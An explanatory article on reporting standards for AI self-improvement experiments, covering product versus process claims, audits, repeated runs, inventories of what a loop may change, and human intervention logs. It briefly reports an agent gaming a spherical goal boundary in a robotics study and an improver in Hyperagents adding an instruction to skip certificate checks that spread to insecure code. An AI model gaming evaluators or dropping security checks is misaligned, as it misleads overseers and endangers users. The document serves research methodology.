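# How to report AI self-improvement experiments: what could change, ablations, repeated runs and uncertainty

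## What a self-improvement experiment is

A self-improvement experiment tests an AI system that changes itself. The system proposes changes to its own instructions, code, memory or learned parameters, tries them on tasks, keeps those that seem to help and repeats the process from the changed version. In some experiments, it can also change the procedure that produces the proposals. A more ambitious goal is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

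*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits I. J. Good with the vision, in 1966, of machines that design more capable successors, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, with early concrete algorithms in 1987. For decades, self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights. Language models shrank the search because they can read an agent's instructions and code and propose sensible edits.

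Most of the experiments are very recent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants on 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, 153 of them from 2026. Of those 153, 47 appeared before September, 51 in September, and 55 in October by the day of the search. Some of the increase may come from the label becoming fashionable, since a search by phrase misses similar work under other names. The search also picks up surveys and position papers, but in 114 of the 173 records, researchers ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result.

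### One round, step by step

A coding agent that repairs bugs, for example, consists of a language model and a *harness*. The model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent (Ren and colleagues call this a scaffold). A self-improving system can update either its weights or its harness. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and harness edits as faster and easier to reverse. The agent in this example edits only its harness.

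Suppose its developers supply 60 programming tasks with automatic tests, and the starting version solves 30. One *round* then goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the harness saves a log of every command, error message and test result. These logs are the system's *stored experience*.
2. The *improver*, the part of the system that proposes changes, reads the logs. Here it is the same language model under a different prompt. The logs show many repairs that the agent submitted without running the project's tests, so the improver writes an edit that forces a test run before submission. The edited agent is a *candidate*.
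3. The *evaluator* runs the candidate on the 60 tasks and counts 33 solved. Because the loop uses this number to decide what to keep, it is a *development score*.
4. A rule compares 33 with 30 and keeps the candidate. This is *promotion*: the next round starts from the edited harness. With a score of 29, the loop would have dropped the edit and gone on from the old version.

The repeated cycle is the *loop*, and one complete execution of it, from the starting harness to the last round, is a *run*. Some real loops score dozens of candidates per round, and some keep an archive of old versions to branch from, but the example is realistic. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2026, also evolved its harness on 60 programming tasks, and Chen and colleagues report that its accuracy on them rose from 50.8% to 93.2%.

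A system can also do better on a task without improving itself in this sense, by thinking for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates such extra computation, which typically leaves no lasting change after the answer, from updates to the system's state. The survey counts both as self-improvement in a wider sense and stresses that many systems mix the two. In an experiment with a loop, lasting changes matter most because later rounds build on them.

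Chen and colleagues classify changes by what they affect. A task-local correction fixes only the current answer. A persistent change alters something the system retains, such as weights, prompts, memory, tools or harness code. The forced test run is an example of a persistent change. A structural change alters the improver, as when the agent rewrites the prompt under which it reads its own logs. A criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. One study may involve several of these changes. Permission to edit the improver does not in itself make the improver better, and a fuller memory may not help with the next task.

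### Why a benchmark score is not enough

In a self-improvement experiment, the system being tested changes during the experiment. Developers running an ordinary benchmark freeze the trained model before testing it, so the score describes that one model. After new versions have replaced it forty times, a self-improving agent has the same name and weights as at the start but perhaps little of the same code, so each score describes only the version that earned it. If the self-improvement loop also rewrites its evaluator in round twenty, the scores before and after that round aren't comparable, and they can rise because the grading got easier.

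Selecting the highest score adds to the problem. Suppose the edit in the example had no effect, and suppose for simplicity that the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. Scoring the agent again would still give 33 or more about 26% of the time. With ten such edits, the chance that at least one reaches 33 is about 95%. Real scores are less noisy than this, because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. But a loop that keeps the highest score still tends to overestimate improvement, because that score is partly luck.

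So a report also needs an *audit*, an evaluation on tasks that were not used to choose changes, checkpoints or settings. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on the tasks that guided its evolution. On two other sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, the finished harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is useful but less than a third as much. These benchmarks also differ from the evolution tasks in content, so the gap does not measure luck alone.

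Each run is also a random draw. Language models sample their outputs, so a second run from the same starting harness may begin with a different edit, which produces different logs and leads to a different second edit. Scoring the finished agent a hundred times would measure that agent's performance precisely, but it would not show whether another run would find one as good.

People also intervene in these experiments. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study whose loop had a strict rule for accepting changes. Each change had to succeed in replays, in side-by-side trials with new scenes, and on a task held out from the search. In 123 rounds, the robot never succeeded at the target task. The evaluator for reaching movements used a spherical boundary around the goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. The researchers made about two repairs to the harness for every skill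 change the loop accepted. They deserve credit for reporting this, because without that figure a reader would attribute the accepted changes to the loop alone.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Without a record of what people did, nobody can tell how much of a system's improvement was self-improvement.

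### The finished system and the process that made it

The same experiment can be used to support two different kinds of claim. Chen and colleagues distinguish product claims, which are about a finished system ("This agent repairs more bugs than the one we started with"), from process claims, which are about a process ("This loop makes agents better").

Their notation makes the difference plain. At round $t$ a loop holds a retained system $S_t$, an improver $I_t$ and a judge $J_t$ that supplies the development scores. Write $u(s)$ for the score that system $s$ would get on average, with a fixed evaluation budget, on the kind of tasks the claim is about. For a run that ends at round $T$, the product claim concerns a single difference:

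$$u(S_T) - u(S_0)$$

A good audit estimates this number, and someone who only wants to use the agent may need nothing else. Process claims are about the procedure that produced $S_T$: whether gains build up over rounds, recur in new runs, come from a better improver, or grow with time.

An agent's scores are not enough to judge the loop that produced them. Suppose the example agent climbs from 30 solved tasks to 50 in ten rounds, then from 50 to 54 in the next ten. Its improver could have got worse, or it could have got better but run out of easy tasks, and the score curve would look the same in both cases. Progress can also speed up when the improver hasn't changed, because it has arrived at a version of the agent that is easier to improve.

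A claim about the process isn't inherently more valuable than a claim about the product. Many useful loops produce better systems with a fixed improver, and a paper that claims only a better system needs evidence only for that. A paper's title is misleading if it describes an improvement in the process when the experiments measured only the product.

### A short history of reporting checklists

For about a decade, machine learning researchers have worried about how their field reports results, mostly with fixed models in mind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came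 from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, examined how well AI papers document their experiments. They took 400 papers from two leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016, excluded the theoretical ones and checked the remaining 325 for sixteen items that another team would need to reproduce the work. These included the research question, pseudocode, data splits, hardware and source code. No paper documented all sixteen, and the average paper documented about a quarter. Several items counted only if the paper mentioned them explicitly, so a paper with an obvious but unstated hypothesis got no credit for it. Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to reproduce any of the results.

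In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues later tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers, spending up to 40 hours on each. They succeeded at least in part with six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but with only five of the fifteen that came with data alone. The gap is wide, though the numbers are small and papers with public code may differ in other ways.

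Conferences responded with checklists. In 2021 NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, used its *Reproducibility Checklist* to ask authors for source code, computing infrastructure, average runtime and the validation score corresponding to each test score. NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine learning conferences, announced a broader checklist the same year. This list drew on an earlier reproducibility checklist and on documentation formats for datasets and models, and added questions about ethics and social impact. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics, took much of its checklist from the NeurIPS one.

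The 2026 version from NeurIPS has sixteen questions. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a sentence or two of justification, and the conference rejects papers without the checklist unreviewed. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors give a reason. Several of the questions bear on a self-improvement experiment, but each stops short of something its reader needs:

| Question | What NeurIPS asks authors to state | What it leaves open for a loop |
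|---|---|---|
| Claims | Whether abstract and introduction match the contribution and its scope | Whether the claim concerns the finished system or the process |
| Experimental setting | Data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | What the loop could alter and what stayed fixed |
| Statistical significance | Error bars and the source of variation behind them | Whether anyone repeated the whole loop |
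| Compute | Hardware, compute per run and in total, and whether the project needed more than the reported experiments | Human labour, and whether the compared conditions had equal budgets |
| Use of language models | Any important or non-standard role in the core method | Which decisions the model made and which people made |

None of the sixteen questions is specifically about human repairs. The general question on reproducibility covers them in principle, since nobody could repeat a result that depended on a dozen manual fixes without knowing about them, but nothing in the guidelines prompts an author to think of them. The questions also omit the pairing of validation and test scores that NAACL requested in 2021, which is close to what a report on a self-improvement loop needs.

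Reporting standards in medicine have a similar limit. CONSORT-AI, a standard for reporting clinical trials of AI, has items on algorithm versions and on the policy for model updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still criticizes it and its sister standard for assuming a static intervention, because a developer may update a model in the middle of a trial. In a self-improvement experiment the updates are the intervention, so a report that treats them as a nuisance omits what the experiment is testing.

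## The claims such studies make and the evidence they report

A report on a self-improvement experiment should state its claim first, because the claim decides which experiments the authors have to run. "The loop works" is too vague. It could mean that the agent got better from round to round, that a second run would also end with a better agent, or that the agent learned to write better edits. An experiment that settles one of these questions can leave the other two untouched. Chen and colleagues therefore divide claims about the process into four, which makes five claims in all:

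| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the initial one | An audit of both on tasks unused for selection, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader independent of the development scores | Higher development scores; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over the rounds | Audit scores at successive rounds, on the same tasks | Development scores for each round; a single audit at the end |
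| Repeatability | New runs from the same start also produce gains | Two or more complete runs, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Repeated scoring of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers at work on identical starting systems with equal budgets, and an audit of the results | A better final system; longer runs; permission to edit the improver |
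| Compounding | The gains from better improvers themselves grow | Several such comparisons over a stated period, with total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful rounds |

### What each claim needs

The product claim needs the least evidence. To test it for the coding agent that initially solved 30 of 60 tasks, researchers would run the first and last versions on fresh tasks, with the same time and tokens for each. If the language model that approved the edits also grades the fresh tasks, any errors it consistently misses will go undetected here too.

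A claim that improvements accumulate needs evidence from the whole run, because evaluating only the last version can't show whether twenty rounds each contributed something or round two produced all the gain. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) required a single run to produce several new best agents, since one lucky rewrite would not show that the loop keeps finding improvements. They also gave every agent the same evaluation budget, tested on tasks that had played no part in selection, and compared the results with a strong human-developed agent. These criteria address how good the final agent is and whether gains accumulate within a run, but not whether a second run would do as well.

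A claim that a result is repeatable needs complete new runs from the same starting system. Authors should also name the *estimand*, the exact quantity they are estimating. The average gain over runs and the probability that a run ends with any gain are both reasonable choices, but they can lead to different conclusions. If nine runs out of ten each lose one task and the tenth gains thirty, the average gain is 2.1 tasks, but the chance of a gain is one in ten. Two runs are too few to show that a result is reliable. When more runs are not feasible, Chen and colleagues suggest that authors restrict the claim to the one run they have.

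To show that the improver got better, researchers need a *same-start comparison*. They apply an earlier and a later improver to identical copies of a system, with equal budgets, and audit what each one produces. The developers of MetaRSI, a 2026 system that revises its own improver, ran this comparison on two copies of one released system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that without a shared start, the later improver may look better only because it had more experience or a stronger system to work with. Chen and colleagues do not consider equal starting scores enough, since two different systems can have the same score. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also recommends separately reporting the cost of building the new improver.

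Many studies run an *evolving-versus-frozen comparison*, in which the improver may change in one run and stays fixed in the other. This is a useful test of whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon contain different agents, so the result can't show that the later improver would improve the same agent more than the earlier one would.

A study that claims compounding needs a series of comparisons from the same starting point. It must also state what is supposed to grow, because an improver's advantage in points and its gain per dollar can move in opposite directions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that dividing one final score by the number of rounds does not establish a rate of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive gain as a successor achieving a comparable further improvement with less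 work than the version that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. It reserves the stronger term, recursive improvement, for such gains over several generations. Savings in work are limited because every improvement takes at least one step. If the first improvement took 40 steps, at most 39 successors in a row can each use fewer steps than the one before. After that, the series can continue only if the improvements get larger or the test conditions change.

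### Why the claims are not steps on a ladder

A claim in the table can be true even if one above it is false. Chen and colleagues reject the idea that each claim includes the ones above it, and counterexamples are easy to construct.

A gain can repeat across runs without growing over further rounds. DataFoundry, a loop that evolves tools for preparing data, did best after two rounds, and a third cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. If every run of such a loop peaked at round two and then declined, the gain at round two would still be repeatable. It is also possible for one run to improve at every audit and the next not to improve at all.

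An improver can get better without the agent's score rising, since the agent may have run out of easy tasks. The better improver's edits may even make the agent worse. Suppose a fresh agent solves four fewer tasks after the earlier improver's edits and one fewer after the later improver's edits. The later improver is better by three tasks, but both do harm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore requires the revised process to produce a positive gain as well as outperform the old one.

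Conversely, a loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better agent, accumulate gains over rounds and do so in every run. Compounding comes closest to depending on another claim, that the improver gets better, because the improver's gains can hardly grow if there are none. Authors need separate evidence for each of the other claims, but only for those they make.

### A census of 114 studies

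Chen and colleagues then counted how often studies report this evidence. Of the 173 records their search returned, they excluded 49 on title and abstract and another ten after reading the full text, mainly theory, surveys, benchmarks and position papers. That left 114 studies, including those whose loops failed. In 90 of the 114, the authors call their own system recursively self-improving, and the main rates describe these 90. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

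For each study, the team recorded 30 items and the passage supporting each one. A language model read every paper and proposed every entry. A human coder who had not seen those entries then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two sets of entries differed in 177 of 900 cases. A third reader settled each disagreement by checking the paper, without knowing which entry was the model's, and sided with the human in 174 cases.

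That is a poor result for the model, so Chen and colleagues tightened their definitions and used the model again to help recode the affected items in every study. Outside the sample, no human checked the individual entries, except that a separate coder, working blind, assessed all the studies that claimed a better improver or seemed to compare improvers.

A *budget-matched comparator* is a baseline that uses the same resources without the self-improvement under test, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. A *null control* is a run with useless feedback or harmless proposals, used to measure how much of a gain comes from selection alone.

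| What the study reports | Studies that call their own system recursively self-improving (90) | Human-checked sample of all eligible studies (29) |
|---|---|---|
| A product test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Audits of two or more complete runs | 22% | 14% |
| A comparator with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |
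| Any uncertainty for the main result | 51% | – |
| A scope wider than the one it tested | 30% | 55% |

The sample has 29 studies because one of the original 30 was ineligible. Some of them mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. Among the 22 that apply the label to their own system, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% audited two or more runs, so the difference in population explains little of the gap between the columns.

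Nearly all of the studies test their product somehow. The 60% in the first row rises to 90% if we also count studies where the separation between test tasks and the loop was partial or unstated. Of the 27 studies this adds, 14 also used the test tasks for selection, such as picking the best checkpoint, five held out only part of the main result, and eight did not state how the test tasks related to the loop.

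Repeated runs are much rarer. 73% of the studies report a single run or don't give a number. Cost is a likely reason, since a full run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts. The 51% of studies that report some uncertainty may make repeated runs seem more common than they are. Only 23 of the 90 studies report more than one run, while 46 report uncertainty, so at least 23 have error bars that measure something other than the variation between runs.

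Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 audited across rounds. Another four audited repeated runs instead, which test whether the end result recurs but not whether the gains accumulated gradually. The other 14 did neither.

The gap between claims and evidence is widest for claims of a better improver. Of the 26 studies that make one, 23 report some related comparison, and in 22 of these the proposed process did better. The exception is STOP, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code. Its self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. Only four of the 26 studies compared improvers from the same start with matched budgets. Three others used the same start but did not state that the budgets matched, seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, and nine compared something else, such as two different methods. More experiments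 of the same designs would not close this gap, because most of these designs don't compare an earlier improver with a later one on the same system.

The label may attract hurried work, so Chen and colleagues also coded twenty established works that Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had selected as representative in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: a survey*. Only two of these turned up in the phrase search. The results were similar, with 45% testing on unused tasks, 25% auditing repeated runs and 20% matching budgets. Eight claimed a better improver, and one of those, STOP again, made a same-start comparison. Practice may be improving. Among the 90 studies, 66% of those posted since September 2026 tested on unused tasks, compared with 46% of earlier ones, but the groups are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

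### How far to trust the rates

The model's mistakes tended to make the product tests look better than they were. In the sampled studies, the model first credited 66% with a test on unused tasks, and the human check reduced that to 41%. The published 60% combines a rate of 45% among 22 checked studies with 65% among the 68 unchecked ones, so the true rate is probably below 60%. The sample is too small to estimate precisely how far below, since its 95% interval for all eligible studies runs from 26% to 59%.

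The rate for repeated runs is more reliable. It is easy to tell from a paper whether it audits two or more runs, and the model and the human agreed on this in 97% of the sampled studies. The difference between 22% and 14% could easily be due to chance. Within the sample, ten studies tested on unused tasks without auditing repeated runs, while two audited repeated runs without testing on unused tasks (p = 0.04), so the imbalance between the two practices remains after the human check.

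By contrast, the first pass undercounted null controls. It found them in 7% of the sampled studies, while the check found them in 28%, so the published 19% may be too low. The count of four in 26 comes from the separate blind coding, but with so few studies the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 6% to 34%.

The scope gap, which compares what a paper presents in its title, abstract and introduction with what it tested, is the least certain figure. Some cases are clear, such as HELIX, which says in its title that a model and its harness evolve together but states in its limitations section that the study trained no updated model. Others are debatable. MetaRSI argues in its abstract that recursive self-improvement must eventually work in sciences where argument, replication or measurement settles what is correct, but its experiments cover coding and science questions with definite answers.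 The abstract is describing an ambition rather than a result, but the census counts statements of motivation towards the gap.

The first two coders agreed on this item in only 53% of the sampled studies. Their kappa was 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human-checked rate of 55% largely reflects one person's reading, which a second person upheld. It suggests that the census figure of 30% is too low, but it doesn't measure how many authors exaggerate.

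### Choosing a reporting standard

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the same measures for every method and set of benchmarks. These are the starting performance, the performance after a fixed improvement budget, the learning curve over rounds, results on held-out tasks, the share of previously solved tasks that the system now fails, and the total resources used, including tool use, time and human input.

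Studies are hard to compare at present, and a common list makes comparison easier. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* that even studies with the same general set-up differ in their benchmarks, task order and the feedback they give. Task order matters because a system can learn from early tasks and do better on later ones. Zhou and colleagues want shared rules for all three, and want every paper to report how much the system improved over its original version.

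Authors are most likely to miss the item on previously solved tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested four self-improving agent systems on twenty tasks from data-driven science and compared 24 evolved versions with their starting versions. Every evolved version did worse on at least eight tasks. Some got worse on twelve but still improved overall because large gains on a few tasks outweighed small losses on the majority, so an average gain alone would have hidden the losses.

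A study could complete every item on the list in Ren and colleagues' survey without testing its own main claim, because no item compares an earlier improver with a later one. Elsewhere, the survey recommends swapping updated components in and out under fixed conditions, but the list doesn't include this.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by tying most items to claims. They ask every study to state its claim and scope, the tasks and graders behind its development scores and its audit, how the authors chose the version they report, and the number of candidates, seeds and cost. Beyond that, authors owe evidence only for the claims they make, though some items depend on circumstances. A null control becomes relevant when the loop scored many candidates, and a budget-matched comparator when the authors credit the loop with the gain. A modest study therefore takes little work to report.

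The standard's weak point is that it relies on someone's judgment of what a study claims. The two coders agreed on whether a study claimed a better improver in 93% of the sampled studies, and on whether it claimed accumulation in 83%. Authors could also avoid the more demanding items by softening a few verbs while keeping an ambitious title. The standard has no item for tasks that the system used to solve but no longer can.

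Wu and colleagues wrote a test protocol that is closer to a plan for running an experiment than a form for reporting one. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, the protocol includes sealed test tasks, audits at scheduled checkpoints, repeated runs, a baseline without updates, controls with equal resources, a control with a frozen improver, and a same-start comparison. Some of these steps need planning in advance, because researchers can't seal test tasks after the loop has trained on them or audit round five if they deleted that version. The full protocol takes a lot of resources, and a team that only wants to show a better agent doesn't need all of it.

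Different readers can apply the protocol's terms fairly consistently. Wu and colleagues described test separation, improver tests and budgets in eight published works. Chen and colleagues coded the same works from the full texts and agreed with them on 20 of 24 points. One disagreement concerned ADAS, a system that searches for agent designs. Wu and colleagues listed its separate validation and test tasks, but Chen and colleagues gave it only partial credit because its developers had used test accuracy to choose which agents to try on new domains.

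Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, also sort evidence by claim, but they ask whether safety constraints and human oversight held up in the same versions that showed the gains. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improver. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the improver added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A study could support any of the five claims without detecting such a fault, because an agent can get better at its tasks while writing code that skips a security check.

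Authors can use more than one scheme. The protocol is most useful before the experiment, and the claim-based standard is most useful for deciding what the paper must contain. Every report, whatever it claims, should include two items from Ren and colleagues' list, newly failed tasks and human input. Chen and colleagues require human input only when it is relevant. If a loop edits code or instructions that affect security, authors should also test whether the original constraints still hold.

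### Paperwork and truth

Critics can object that all of these schemes assess what papers report, not whether it is true. An entry in the census shows only that a paper describes a control. The researchers may have run it badly, and others may have run good controls without reporting them. Chen and colleagues also sort studies into five tiers of evidence, and a study keeps its tier whether or not its loop worked. Thirteen of the 90 studies reach the top tier, which requires a product test, a process test and an improver comparison with a matched budget. Even in that tier, a study's product test and improver comparison may use different benchmarks.

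The objection is fair for some items. The eight studies that don't explain how their test tasks relate to the loop might gain full credit by adding one sentence. Other omissions reflect missing evidence, which better writing can't supply. Running a loop once doesn't show whether it would work again, and a claim to have built a better improver needs a comparison with the old one on the same system.

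Readers can compare development scores with an audit in 26 of the 90 studies, and 22 of those report that some gain in development scores carried over only partly to the audit, or not at all. This is not a failure rate, since researchers may be more inclined to publish the comparison when it reveals a problem, and a few of the cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant. It is still a good reason to want the comparison from the other 64. Documentation also seems to go with results that hold up. Gundersen and colleagues had far more success in reproducing papers that came with code.

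Good reporting can't replace independent testing. Hyperagents reaches the top tier in the census coding, with held-out tasks, repeated runs and an improver comparison at a matched budget. In the RecurSciBench tests, only two of Hyperagents' six evolved versions improved overall, compared with all six for EvoScientist, another of the four systems. The original study tested Hyperagents on different tasks, so both results can be correct. Readers can tell this only because both papers state which tasks they used.

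## Recording what could change and who could intervene

If a loop ends with a better agent, the improvement may have come from the loop or from the people who kept it running. To tell which, readers need an inventory that lists every component of the system and who or what could alter it, and an intervention log that lists what people did. An *intervention* is any human action that alters the system, its evaluator or its resources before, between or during runs.

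### Drawing the boundary

The inventory describes the *mutable boundary*, the line between what the loop may alter and what stays fixed. To draw this line, authors first have to define the system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, uses the example of a neural network in training. If an outside trainer updates the network, the network has not modified itself, but the network and its training algorithm together may have. Authors can use either definition if they state it, but defining the system as the whole training pipeline doesn't make the network inside it self-modifying.

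Koch also separates what a system can represent about itself from what it can change. An improver that cannot edit the tests but can read them can still write code that passes those tests and no others, so the inventory needs separate entries for reading and writing. For each component, authors should state:

- the starting version, precisely enough for someone else to load it (a model name with its settings, a file, a commit)
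- who or what may write to it
- what the loop can read of it
- what enforces the limit
- what in fact changed by the end of the run

Reports can easily be vague about how limits on changes are enforced. The task prompt in *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for self-improving agents, clearly permits the agent to train the model, modify the harness or do both. It also states that a replacement ends the current generation once a controller accepts it, and that the loading checks establish only that the replacement runs, so an accepted replacement may not be an improvement. But a model can ignore instructions in a prompt, so anything that must stay fixed needs protection outside the model, such as read-only files or a comparison of file hashes after each round.

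### An inventory for a robot agent

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a loop that can change unusually little. The language model DeepSeek-flash controls a simulated robot arm through nine basic tools, for actions such as measuring the scene and moving or closing the gripper. Its tasks are tabletop rearrangements, such as sorting cubes or rebuilding a tower. The model's weights stay frozen, and the loop may rewrite only two short texts in the harness: *rules* about how to act, and *facts* about the robot and its tools.

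In each round, the agent first attempts 24 training tasks. A language model, called the proposer, reads the failures and writes new rules and facts. A program called the gate checks the text. The agent then attempts 24 validation tasks, three times with the old harness and three times with the new one. The loop promotes the new harness if, compared with the old one, it passes at least three more of its 72 attempts and has no more unsafe episodes. An episode is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table.

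The paper contains nearly everything an inventory needs, though not in one place. Put together, it looks like this:

| Component | Starting version | Who or what may write to it | What the loop can read | What enforces the limit | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek-flash, thinking set to "high" | Nobody in the study, though the vendor could | Outputs only | No training step; a model fingerprint on each episode | Nothing known |
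| Fixed prompts | Operating guide and interface card | Researchers | All of the text | Byte-for-byte identity with the original | Nothing |
| Rules and facts | The interface-only harness | Proposer | All of the text | The gate, then validation | Eleven rules and ten facts in one published harness |
| Tools and simulator code | Nine tools; arm model pinned to one commit | Researchers | Tool results | Byte-for-byte identity; a simulator fingerprint | Nothing |
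| Training data | None; each run collects its own | Agent, by acting | Failed episodes and three successes | The fixed procedure selects them | New episodes every round |
| Memory of candidates | Empty | The procedure | Results of the last two candidates | The fixed procedure | New entries every round |
| Improver | A method text that guides the proposer | Researchers between runs; a model in a later experiment | All of the text | A second gate and a separate validation set | The loop kept one of six rewrites |
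| Evaluator | A checker that reads the simulator's true state | Researchers | Proposer: findings on training failures. Agent: nothing | The checker runs after the episode | Treatment of service outages |
| Promotion rule | Three more passes, no more unsafe episodes | Researchers | Outcomes for earlier candidates | Outside the loop's reach | No change listed |
| Task sets | Five sets with separate seeds | Researchers | Training episodes, validation summaries, nothing from two held-out sets | Separate seeds; different skill sequences in the held-out sets | Nothing |
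| Budget | 14 model requests per task | Researchers | The limit, and how many failures hit it | A proxy stops the episode | Nothing after the pilot, apart from a separate check at 20 |
| Permissions | Any move the arm can make | Researchers | Error codes | The tools refuse impossible moves | Nothing |

The gate makes the narrow boundary credible. It limits the rules to twelve bullets and 2,400 characters, and rejects any rule that contains a number or names an object or a task. Every number in a fact must appear in a tool result that the fact cites. A reader can therefore trace the arm's stated reach, 0.12 to 0.46 metres, to one tool call in one failed episode.

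The column on reading also records access that a list of editable files would miss. The agent never sees the checker, but the proposer sees the checker's findings on failed training episodes. If the checker had a flaw, the loop could learn to exploit it without being able to edit the checker's code. This is less likely here than with a model as judge, because the checker reads the true positions of the objects.

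The permissions row mattered for safety. One part of the gripper sits 12 mm below the tip, but the tools report only the tip's position. Since the gate admits only facts supported by a cited tool result, the loop could not have recorded this offset. All seven table contacts on held-out tasks involved that part and happened under improved harnesses. Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's motion should enforce the clearance, where the loop cannot alter it.

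### Permitted change and actual change

The starting harness passed 42 of 99 attempts at held-out tasks. The harnesses kept after five runs of the loop passed between 60 and 84. All 57 of the starting harness's failures came from running out of model requests, and the loop mostly learned to use fewer. Under the most influential rule, the agent puts a whole pick-and-place movement into one request instead of several.

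A system can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, because AI auditors often check only whether anyone has retrained the model. They suggest that rewriting the tools and tests around a frozen model could widen the set of changes it can reach, and so delay the point where improvement levels off. They propose testing this by holding the model fixed and adding new capabilities to the harness one at a time, but they did not run the experiment. The robot study doesn't test their hypothesis either, but it does show that "frozen weights" is an incomplete description, since the robot agent doubled its score in its best run and most of the gains came with the first or second promotion.

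A loop doesn't necessarily change what it is allowed to edit. The five runs used the second and third versions of the procedure. A sixth run, with the first version, promoted nothing and ended with the harness it started from. If a report lists only what the loop was allowed to edit, readers can't tell such a run from the others. The last column of the inventory should therefore give the number of promotions and, where possible, the difference between the first and last versions of each file.

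Authors should list lasting changes separately from corrections made for one task. In one held-out episode, the simulator moved the top cube off a tower the agent was building, and the agent rescanned the scene and rebuilt the tower. That correction ended with the episode, but the rule about packing movements into one request stayed in the harness for later tasks. Authors can test whether a change lasts by starting a fresh session on an unrelated task and checking whether the change is still there.

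Changes can also last in places where nobody looks. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a written self-description that favoured careful answers, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive ones. The agent built up memories under the second description before Tallam restored the first. On five ambiguous workplace tasks, another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. About two-thirds of the shift remained:

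$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The experiment used only one judge model and five tasks, so the exact fraction means little. But the result is still a good reason to give memory its own row. To start a second run from the same state as the first, researchers must restore the memory as well as the prompts.

### What belongs in the intervention log

The log should first list who could stop the loop, repair it, approve a change or redirect it, even if they never did so. It should then record each intervention with the date or round, the person or role, the action, the reason, the runs it affected and the results that the person had already seen.

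An approval step can make oversight look stronger than it was. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026), an agent could modify its own validation tools over seven cycles, but only a person could promote a candidate. Each entry in the study's ledger carried a cryptographic hash, so that later tampering would show. Four candidates passed the automatic checks, and the person approved all four. One other candidate failed, and two cycles proposed nothing. The ledger makes this history trustworthy, but it can't show whether the person would ever have rejected a candidate that had passed the automatic checks. The same person also designed and ran the experiment, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

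Yang and Xu publish a list of their own interventions, which fits the form well:

| When | What the researchers did | What they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement run | Fixed the starting harness and the limit of 14 requests | A pilot |
| After testing the first version of the procedure | Told the proposer to save requests, gave it a memory of earlier candidates, and changed the handling of service failures and the rounding of numbers in facts | Its score on one held-out set |
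| After testing the second version | Let the gate drop single facts and allowed three proposals per round | Scores on both held-out sets |
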